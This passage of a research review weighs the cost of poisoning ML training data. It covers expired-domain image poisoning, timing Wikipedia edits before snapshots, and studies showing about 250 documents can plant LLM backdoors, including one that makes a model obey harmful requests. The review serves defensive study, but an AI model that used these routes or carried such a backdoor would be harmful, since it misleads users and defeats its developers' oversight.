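Another difference is the speed of feedback. An evader can often try something, see whether the detector flags it and try again. This trial and error can replace knowledge of the model and can be quite systematic. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to find promising changes to a file and then tests them. It suggests that a real attacker could instead test random changes and keep the best. That attacker would be optimizing without computing a gradient, so the title of the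 2023 paper could be true even if attackers always optimized.

An attacker who poisons training data can't see the effect until the victim retrains the model. If the victim retrains a spam filter every week, the attacker sees 52 results a year and would need over six years to collect the 320 that the contest winners used.

Poisoners who get no feedback can compute the poison in advance on a surrogate model, or they can send a large amount of crude material and hope it works. The spammers who attacked Gmail chose the second method. The evidence that attackers guess comes mainly from settings where they can see whether a guess worked, so it doesn't establish which method poisoners would choose without feedback.

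The phishers of July 2022 also got slow feedback. To learn whether the detector had recognized a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. They still seem to have used crude tactics, so slow feedback alone evidently doesn't drive attackers to compute their attacks, though it makes guessing less rewarding.

### How much silence can prove

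None of these studies found an optimized poisoning attack. The 2022 survey of 139 practitioners included one report of poisoning, but it was too vague to show whether the attack was optimized. How strongly this suggests that such attacks are rare depends on how likely victims are to notice them.

Suppose that each respondent had the same chance p of having experienced an optimized poisoning attack, and that everyone who experienced one noticed and reported it. The chance that nobody among 139 people reports one is then

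(1 − p)¹³⁹

If the true rate p is 1%, the chance that nobody in a sample of 139 reports the event is about 25%, so having no reports would not be surprising. The chance falls to roughly 5% when p is 3/139, or 2.2%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of no reports would be less than one in twenty. The 3 appears because e⁻³ is about 0.05, and dividing 3 by the sample size gives the approximate bound for any large sample in which nobody reports the event.

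If victims notice only one optimized attack in ten, the chance that a respondent reports one is p/10. The 2.2% limit then applies to p/10, so the upper bound on p rises to about 22%. If victims notice only one in fifty, the bound exceeds 100%, so the lack of reports from 139 people doesn't rule out any value of p.

| Share of attacks that victims notice | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| All | 2.2% |
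| One in ten | 22% |
| One in fifty | None |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be zero in every row. They assume a random sample, which the survey did not have. Leaving out the 35 respondents who may have been academics without industry experience raises the first bound to 2.9%. If the vague report did describe an optimized attack, the bound for the full sample would be about 3.4%.

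Victims probably notice only a small share of optimized poisonings, though nobody knows the exact figure. Clean-label poisons don't cause a surge as mass false reports do, and when a targeted attack succeeds, the victim sees only one mistake among the many that any model makes.

A difference in how often victims notice crude and optimized attacks can distort any comparison between the two. If there were 1,000 of each, and victims noticed half of the crude attacks and 1% of the optimized ones, they would report 500 crude attacks and 10 optimized ones. A researcher who counted the reports would conclude that crude attacks were 50 times as common.

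There would also be no reports if nobody had ever tried optimized poisoning, so the lack of reports is not a sign of hidden attacks. Cost, lack of access and slow feedback make optimized poisoning unattractive to most criminals, regardless of how observant victims are.

Some evidence doesn't depend on a victim noticing the attack. Criminals already sell services that test malware against antivirus products. If they also sold tools for computing poisons, researchers who watch those markets could find them. A company could also plant optimized poisons in a test copy of its training data and count how many its staff find, which would replace the guessed "one in ten" with a measured rate.

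On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could identify a computed attack after it has happened. They have published screenshots of the 100 phishing pages so that other researchers can test such methods. To use such methods on poisoning, a company would need to keep the exact data it trained on and a record of who supplied each example.

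## What optimization adds and when it is worth its cost

Optimizing poison makes sense for an attacker if it reduces the number of poisoned samples needed by enough to justify the extra work, or if crude poison would fail in any quantity. A small worked example shows where the reduction comes from and how much of it depends on the victim's defences.

### A toy classifier

A classifier sorts items into class A or class B by a single number. Its training data contains 90 items of each class. The A items average 0 and the B items average 10, so the classifier sets its boundary at the midpoint, 5, and labels anything below that as A.

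The attacker has an item at 5.4 and wants the classifier to call it A. The boundary must therefore rise above 5.4, which means that the two averages must add up to more than 10.8. The attacker can add items labelled A but can't change the B items, so the average of A has to rise from 0 to more than 0.8. After the attacker adds n items at position x, that average is

nx / (90 + n)

A crude attacker takes ordinary B items, with values of about 10, and labels them A. A better-informed attacker knows that the developer discards values above 20 before training, so they give every poisoned item a value of exactly 20.

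| Poisons | Position | New average of A | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 70/97 = 0.72 | 5.36 |
| 8 | 10 | 80/98 = 0.82 | 5.41 |
| 3 | 20 | 60/93 = 0.65 | 5.32 |
| 4 | 20 | 80/94 = 0.85 | 5.43 |

The crude attack takes eight poisons and the informed attack takes four.

The optimization is trivial here because moving a poison to the right always raises the boundary, so the best position is as far right as the developer allows. If the developer discarded nothing, a single poison at 73 would be enough. The hard part for the attacker is finding the limit. An attacker who guesses 25 loses every poison, and one who cautiously chooses 15 needs six. The developer can also make knowing the limit nearly useless by lowering it to 12, because the informed attacker then needs seven poisons and saves only one.

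### The price of a saved poison

Suppose it costs K dollars to find out the limit and c dollars to place each poison. The knowledge pays only if

K < c × (poisons in the crude attack − poisons in the informed attack)

If K is $500 and the informed attack saves four poisons, it is cheaper than the crude attack only when each poison costs more than $125. At $25 per poison, the crude attack costs $200 and the informed one $600. At $150 per poison, the crude attack costs $1,200 and the informed one $1,100.

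The attacker pays K once, but the number of poisons needed grows with the training set. With 90,000 items in each class instead of 90, the crude attack takes 7,827 poisons and the informed one takes 3,751. The informed attack saves 4,076 poisons, so the knowledge is worth K if each poison costs more than about 12 cents. Larger datasets therefore favour the informed attacker, provided that K stays the same. K stays the same for a fixed cutoff, but an attacker who has to train a surrogate model on similar data will pay more as the data grows.

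Detection can reverse the result. In the $150 case, the informed attack is $100 cheaper. But a poison at 20 is far from every genuine A item, so a reviewer might notice it 10% of the time, compared with 2% for an ordinary B item with a false label. The chance that the reviewer catches at least one poison is then 34% for the informed attack's four extreme items and 15% for the eight ordinary ones. If getting caught costs the attacker $1,000 in lost accounts, the informed attack carries about $195 more in expected losses and is no longer cheaper. Detection can also favour the informed attacker, for instance if the victim looks for sudden surges in submissions and never inspects single items.

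By contrast, limits on submissions can give attackers a reason to optimize. Suppose an account costs $1 and the attacker is poisoning the larger dataset. If each account can file 10,000 reports, saving 4,076 reports is worth about 41 cents. A cap of 20 reports per account raises the saving to about $204, still less than the $500 cost of the knowledge. A cap of five raises it to $815, which exceeds that cost. A strict limit on total submissions may make the crude attack impossible, and the attacker then has to compare the full cost of the informed attack with the value of success.

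Labour affects both sides of the calculation. Someone who writes every false report by hand saves time by needing fewer, but a script can file 8,000 reports with little more effort than eight. K is also mostly labour, since finding out how a company screens its data can take weeks.

### Neural networks that ignore false labels

The rule assumes that a crude attacker can match the informed one by adding more poison, which may not be true of neural networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) compared false labels with optimized poisons in availability attacks. Each attack added images equal to 3% of the training set, or about 1,260 for the MNIST digits. The optimizing attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test data. This attacker used a second neural network to alter copies of training images and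 kept the correct labels.

The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points. The hours are for the optimized attack, since false labels take no computation.

| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Fall with false labels | Fall with optimized poisons | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 |
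| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 |

Against logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per pixel for each class, false labels did more than half as much damage as optimized poisons. Against ResNet-18, optimized poisons did about 35 times as much damage as false labels. How much optimization helps therefore depends heavily on the victim's model, and a spam filter with one weight per word is more like logistic regression than ResNet-18.

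Lu and colleagues also tried adding as many false labels as genuine examples. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the three-layer network and 0.07 for the convolutional one. If that is right, no realistic quantity of false labels could replace the optimized poisons.

But the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's rule for false labels, which turns a digit y into 10 − y. Under that rule every mislabelled 3 becomes a 7, so the training data would contain as many 3s labelled "7" as "3", and the network should often confuse the two. The result is more plausible if the false labels in this test were random, because each wrong label would then be much rarer than the right one. An attacker who always gives a digit the same wrong label might do far better than these figures suggest.

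Other experiments in the paper show that nearly all the benefit of optimization came from anticipating how the victim would retrain. When the attacker computed the poisons against a fixed copy of the three-layer network, accuracy fell by only 0.02 points. When the attacker retrained that copy for 20 steps after each change to the poisons, accuracy fell by 1.50 points. A different schedule with ten times the computation increased the fall only to 1.71 points. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that in evasion, too, testing more candidate changes at each step helps only up to a point.

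An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model could compute poisons on a different model and lose little of their effect, depending on the surrogate. Poisons computed on the convolutional network reduced the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poisons computed on the three-layer network itself. Poisons computed on logistic regression reduced it by only 0.12 points, so a convolutional network might be the better surrogate. These tests covered three models and one dataset of digits, and the attacker still had the victim's training data.

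Screening the data didn't remove the advantage either. Lu and colleagues used Sever, a defence that looks for examples with unusual gradients, to remove the most suspicious 3% of the training set. The convolutional network's accuracy then fell by 0.98 points instead of 1.11. Unlike the poisons at 20 in the toy example, these optimized images didn't stand out enough for the defence to remove most of them.

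It is still unclear whether the damage is worth the effort. A fall in accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02% more than doubles the number of errors, but most users of a digit reader would hardly notice. The metagradient attack of 2025 did much more damage on CIFAR-10, but only an attacker who knows the details of training can use it.

Processor time is probably not the main expense. The ResNet-18 attack ran on eight graphics processors. Even if all eight ran for the full 162 hours, at an assumed $1 an hour each, the bill would be about $1,300. Getting a company's training data could easily cost more. Konstantin Berlin made a similar point about evasion in a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said the engineering is the expensive part, because the attacker needs a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common pattern.

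### Poisoning a model that trains on phones

A poison's price is easier to estimate when each one requires a physical device. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a small sample of phones or other devices. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages these updates to adjust the model, then repeats the process with another sample. Google uses this method to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard.

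*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined how many devices an attacker could afford to control. Leading published attacks assumed control of up to 25% of devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion, and the attacker would still have to break into them.

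The attacker might also need engineers to avoid malware detection and to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud. The toy rule doesn't account for the possibility that an attacker who can afford the attack may earn more by doing something else.

They put the practical maximum at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who only corrupts the data on them, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and writes the updates directly. Writing updates is called model poisoning and isn't strictly data poisoning, because no training example changes. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of real attacks. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them knowledge of such systems but also an interest in finding them safe.

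They tested both attacks against a server that simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | False labels on 0.1% of devices | Malicious updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The attacker who wrote the updates did more damage in both cases, with a tenth as many devices. This advantage comes from access to the device and owes little to optimization, since against plain averaging the attacker just picks a harmful direction and multiplies the update by an enormous number. On a third dataset, FEMNIST, it is unclear which attack was stronger, because the paper's introduction gives a fall of 2 points for false labels and 10 for malicious updates, but its results section gives about 5 and 2.

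Their accuracy measure may also make the system look safer than it is. They took the highest accuracy the model reached in any round of training, so if an attack ruined the model late in training, the score would still reflect the best earlier round. That is fair if the company keeps old versions and can tell which was best, but not if it releases the last one.

A comparison of two ways to choose false labels tests the value of an attacker's knowledge more directly. One attacker replaced each label according to a fixed rule. Another trained a surrogate model on the compromised devices' data and gave each example the label that the surrogate considered least likely. Neither method was better on every dataset, so training a surrogate would have given an attacker no reliable advantage over using the fixed rule. The surrogate also helped less when its architecture differed from the real model's.

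Shejwalkar and colleagues chose false labels over gradient-based poisons because, in an earlier test, computing such poisons for part of MNIST took about ten days and the poisons were ineffective. The choice was reasonable given the methods of the time, but it means their results don't rule out a better optimized data attack.

Even false labels needed a lot of data to work. In the main CIFAR-10 test, each compromised device trained on 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest device had about 50. With the poison limited to 100 times the average amount, false labels had a negligible effect even when the attacker controlled 10% of the devices. The server can't check how much data a phone holds, so the app on the phone would have to enforce the limit. The limit works against an attacker who can change the data but not the app.

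Another simple defence, norm-bounding, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size to that size before the server averages the updates. In the experiments, the attacker knew the limit and scaled every malicious update to match it exactly, much as the informed attacker in the toy example puts every poison at 20. With up to 1% of the devices compromised, accuracy still fell by less than one point on all three datasets. Knowing the limit helps little when the limit is tight and the attacker controls few devices.

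Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that even a few points of lost accuracy might benefit a competitor, and that the victim might never notice. A provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%.

### Choosing an easier target

In a targeted attack, choosing a different target may reduce the number of poisons needed by more than improving the calculation would. Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching works much better on some images than on others. They also varied the poison budget for the ten easiest and ten hardest CIFAR-10 images, judged by how consistently clean models classified them.

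| Budget | Poisons | Success on the easiest images | Success on the hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 70% | – |
| 0.25% | 125 | 97.5% | – |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 63.8% |
| 2% | 1,000 | – | 77.5% |
| 5% | 2,500 | – | 72.5% |

Fifty poisons worked about as often on an easy image as 2,500 did on a hard one. Once the budget passed 2%, the success rate on hard images didn't rise steadily, so adding more poison largely didn't help. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only ten images, but the fiftyfold difference in the number of poisons is very large.

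Finding an easy image also takes computation. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models to rank the CIFAR-10 images. The estimate from a clean model's weights is faster, at about 1.3 seconds per image. The ranking isn't always informative. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, gradient matching aimed at one particular wrong label succeeded in 25% of attempts on supposedly easy images and 66% on supposedly hard ones, so an attacker who relied on the ranking would have chosen worse targets.

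A better algorithm can also take little compute. Xu and colleagues tested two attacks on victims who retrain only the last layer of a downloaded network: feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, which places several poisons around the target in feature space. Feature collision succeeded in 28% of attempts on easy images and 1% on hard ones, compared with 95% and 50% for Bullseye Polytope. Both attacks took less than two minutes to compute. An attacker who has everything needed for feature collision therefore has little reason to choose it over Bullseye Polytope.

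None of these experiments includes a crude targeted attack, so they don't measure how many fewer poisons an optimized attack needs. The obvious baseline is to submit copies of the target image with the false label the attacker wants. If the victim accepts labels from outsiders and nobody checks them, this attack may work without any gradients.

### Counting the whole cost

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that threat models should cover the whole system and count human effort as well as computing time and queries.

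They ask researchers to state what the attacker knows about every component, and whether the attacker can read it, change it or both. For poisoning, this includes the components that collect the training data. In the toy example, a description of the classifier alone would leave out the rule that discards values above 20, which is the only thing worth the attacker's effort to learn. Describing the whole system may also reveal an easier attack. Apruzzese and colleagues cite research in which the attacker corrupts a model by changing the source code of its training program instead of the data.

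They then describe a three-step assessment. A system's designer first compares the attacker's likely benefit with the cost of the attack, to judge how likely someone is to try it. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to estimate the risk, and finally weighs the risk against the cost of a defence. A harmful but very expensive attack may not justify a defence that slows every training run.

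The attacker's benefit and the victim's loss are separate quantities in this scheme. A rival who makes a keyboard app slightly less accurate might gain a few customers, while its owner loses many more or none. The cost rule for the toy attack covers only the attacker's choice between two methods, so it can't be used to decide whether a defence is worthwhile.

Of the 88 security papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 57% tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, and 27% didn't mention cost. To estimate the human time, they suggest measuring how long the attack's code took to write, for example from the dated changes in its Git repository, though they call this method imperfect.

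A code repository is an imperfect measure of the effort behind an attack. It doesn't record the days someone spent reading, negotiating for data or pursuing an idea that never became code. It also reflects the work of inventing the attack, though a later attacker may only need to download the code. And a week of an engineer's time is harder to spare for a lone spammer than for an intelligence agency with salaried staff.

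The computing time that optimization requires also changes quickly. Lu and colleagues ran an optimized attack from 2017 against the convolutional network for MNIST, which took 2,153 hours and reduced accuracy by 0.09 points. Their own 2022 attack took 75 hours and reduced accuracy by 1.11 points. An estimate based on the older method would have overstated the computing time by a factor of almost 30 and understated the damage by a factor of 12. Packaged tools and AI agents may also reduce the human effort required.

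These objections make it hard to put a precise price on an attack, but a defender rarely needs one. In the toy example, the knowledge costs $500 and pays for itself only if each poison costs more than $125. If poisons cost between $1 and $10, the crude attack is cheaper. The defender can also calculate how far K, the cost of the knowledge, would have to fall for an attacker to start optimizing. If optimization saves four poisons at $10 each, K would have to fall below $40, and a published description of the company's screening rules could make that knowledge free.

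## Research that starts from cheap access to data

The price of placing one poison was an assumption in the toy classifier, but some researchers have tried to measure it. They leave out the optimization and ask how much training data an attacker with little money and no inside knowledge could reach. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that hundreds of papers presume an attacker can alter the dataset, and it tests whether anyone could. The team included Hyrum Anderson, who had voiced industry's complaint about academic research two years earlier.

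### Expired domains in image datasets

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Publishers don't distribute the pictures themselves because storing them would cost too much and sharing them could raise copyright and privacy problems. People who train on such a dataset download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures its old addresses deliver.

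Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address. They examined ten datasets. In LAION-2B-en, a list of 2.3 billion images, 0.29% were on expired domains. In PubFig, a list of celebrity photographs from 2010, the figure was 6.48%. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because its publisher had taken almost a year to compile it.

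At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. The paper's text says $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset, but its table lists 0.01% to 0.61%. The percentages are highest for the smallest datasets, so 0.61% of FaceScrub is only about 600 images, while 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is more than 230,000.

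Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To find out how many people still download them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests. By a conservative count, they saw over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

### One picture under a thousand captions

An attacker who buys a domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their captions, which are fixed in the published list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the pictures is enough to poison a model by training a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, on a local copy of LAION-400M.

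Researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple", and paired each with a picture of something else. For each label, they found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on purchasable domains, and replaced them all with copies of the paired picture. The trained model mislabeled the picture in six out of ten cases. In a second test, they put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, and a safety filter built on the model flagged nine of the ten pictures.

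This attack is close to the crude baseline that the gradient matching experiments lacked. The attacker computed nothing and needed no knowledge of the model. Each target label required poisoning 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten labels cost at most $1,000, or about $100 per label. By the cost rule from the toy example, even an optimized attack that needed no poisons would save this attacker only about $100 per label.

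The result comes from a single training run with ten targets for each goal, so the percentages are rough. As with gradient matching, the researchers measured success on the exact picture the attacker planted. A developer who removes duplicate pictures before training would probably stop this version of the attack. To get past that check, the attacker would have to vary the copies, which takes some effort but doesn't require gradients.

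### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

The other route is Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers reverse most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on official snapshots rather than the live site. A snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer corrects the page soon afterwards. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time an edit to appear just before it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

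The researchers studied 18 months of past edits, without making any themselves, to work out how precisely an attacker could predict when an article would be copied into the snapshot and how long volunteers took to reverse bad changes. They estimated that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The paper acknowledges that an attacker would never alter that many articles in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans those who abuse it. The estimate is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot.

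The effect of poisoning Wikipedia depends on the training set. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words that trained BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. If an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the data, poisoning Wikipedia has become much less useful as training sets have grown.

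### Fingerprints and waiting periods

Publishers can defend against split-view poisoning simply by adding a cryptographic hash to each entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The download program then discards every picture whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets began to offer hashes, and the researchers added hash checking as an option in the most popular download tool.

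The hash check also discards good data. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing its pictures. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match it. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

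For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that a one-day wait would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. They told Wikipedia about the weakness and the remedies, but report no change to its procedure.

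The paper's peer reviewers accepted it but objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. The reviewers' objection explains why such work is uncommon, and a working group at Dagstuhl had noticed the same problem with incentives.

### The 250-document study

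Earlier experiments on language models usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether that share matters. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the usual amount of text for its size, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

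The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They trained every configuration three times and also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

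Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100.

The table shows why this matters for someone with a small budget. Its last column gives the number of documents, at the same average length of 1,680 tokens, that an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the text.

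| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, the attacker's costs stay the same with each new generation of models, while the amount of web text that the attacker might get into grows. The costs would rise with each generation if the attack instead needed a constant share of the training data.

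A fixed poison count also removes one reason to optimize. In the toy classifier, knowledge that halved the number of poisons saved more of them as the data grew. An attacker who needs 250 documents at any scale can save at most 250. If each costs a dollar to place, a better design is worth at most $250.

A likely explanation is that the trigger never occurs in ordinary text. In the toy example, every clean item pulls the average back, but no clean document teaches a language model what should follow a phrase that only the attacker uses. The paper itself points to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples. This fits Anthropic's published charts, in which the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and somewhat over 100 in the two largest.

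### Where the constant count may not hold

The experiments tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so "near-constant" means that the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models.

Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the language from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They tested a dangerous behaviour only in fine-tuning, where the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an outsider can't get examples into fine-tuning data by posting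 them on a website. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply the data, but they add that the practicality of this is less well studied.

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine whether a backdoor works. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports 15 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-8B, an open model, each with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples and a trigger meant to make the model answer in German. The runs differed in batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each weight update. The backdoor never worked with batches of 16, 32 or 64. With batches of 128, its success rate was 30% in one run and 0% in the other two, and with batches of 256 the rates were 24%, 2% and 24%.

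The attacker's 500 examples were the same throughout, so a setting that only the victim controls determined whether the attack failed or partly succeeded. The type of clean data also mattered. Much of it was number sequences, and the backdoor disappeared when general instructions replaced all of them. A training set with so many number sequences is unusual, which limits the comparison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with batches of 32 and found a clear relation between the number of poisoned examples and success, so the two setups must differ in more than batch size. Even so, an attacker who relies on a fixed number of poisoned examples also relies on training settings that outsiders seldom know.

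Another open question is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage, survives the safety training that follows. Souly and colleagues did not test this and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. When they kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors through three later training stages in models that write computer commands. After those stages, the models never produced the attacker's command in a standard test without the trigger, and their ordinary abilities matched those of clean models, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor. But the poison rate was 0.1%, about 600 times the share of training data that 250 documents made up for the largest model in the 2025 study, so the results don't show whether so few documents would have a lasting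 effect.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the share still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Diluting the poison tenfold cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1 and to a hundredth if a is 2. The fitted value of a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training, but any positive value means a fixed number of documents does less harm as the dataset grows. The complaint that researchers assume too much data is therefore still reasonable for availability attacks on large models.

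### Medical misinformation

False claims about a real subject differ from a secret trigger because clean text on the same subject contradicts them. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset (summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

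*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks. The review calls the process low-cost and technically simple, and the attacker only has to produce false medical text.

The 4.8% increase is modest, and it concerns prompts that the researchers designed to provoke bad answers. But the attack needs no trigger, so the false information could reach any patient or doctor who asks about the subject. In the 13-billion-parameter model's 260-billion-token dataset, 0.001% would be about 1,500 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is six times their 250, but one person could still write that many with a chatbot's help.

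Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and about one in five of its alarms was false. Because it checks answers rather than training data, it should work equally well when a chatbot picks up a falsehood from a web search. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes planted text as often a more urgent problem than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents, but it refers to text that contains instructions to the model, not false medical claims.

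### From a web comment to a training set

Training experiments usually start with the poison already in the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how likely poison is to reach a dataset if an attacker posts comments on other people's websites. The researchers worked on local copies of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on live sites. They replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the filters published by Dolma 3's developers.

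| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The paper combines this with the 2025 result and concludes that an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated posting makes possible. That overstates the work in one way, because most of those pages have no comments and an attacker would skip them. At the rates in the table, about 6,300 posted comments would yield 250 survivors if every site accepted them. Many sites would not, and the paper notes that their defences against bots could not be observed.

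In another way, the combination makes the attack look too easy. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the paper's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in normal prose. The 250-document result used gibberish, which is therefore one of the easier kinds of poison to remove.

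The researchers also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on invented praise for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. For the largest model, the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents. It raised the model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After ordinary instruction training on clean data, the preference fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Larger models were no harder to poison at first, but at the highest dose the two largest kept less than 15% of the effect after instruction training, while the smallest kept about 40%.

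### What cheap access does to the critique

These experiments support the critics' view that crude methods can be enough. The attackers used copied pictures, random text and invented claims, and none computed a gradient. But no study also ran an optimized attack on the same task, so optimization might still help, for example by making the poison harder to find. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others, who used gradients to teach a model responses that never appear in its training data. A filter that searches the data for the unwanted text would find nothing.

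The same experiments weaken the charge that academic poisoning is unrealistic, at least for models trained on the open web. Gradient matching needed to poison 0.05% of ImageNet, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least that share of LAION-400M, which is about 300 times larger. The experiments don't make it more realistic to assume that an attacker controls 10% of the data. Only 0.71% of LAION-400M was on expired domains, so an attacker could not have bought 10% this way. These routes also don't reach the private data that many practitioners say they use, although a company that starts from a downloaded model may inherit the effects of any poison in the data its developer collected.

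Researchers in this area largely accept the criticism about what attackers know, and assume an attacker who knows only what is public. For open datasets, a lot is public. Anyone can download the list of images, and some developers, such as Dolma 3's, publish their filters, so an attacker can test poisons against the filters in advance and keep the ones that pass. This would be optimization by trial and error, with the quick feedback that poisoners otherwise lack.

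No study has carried one attack through every stage:

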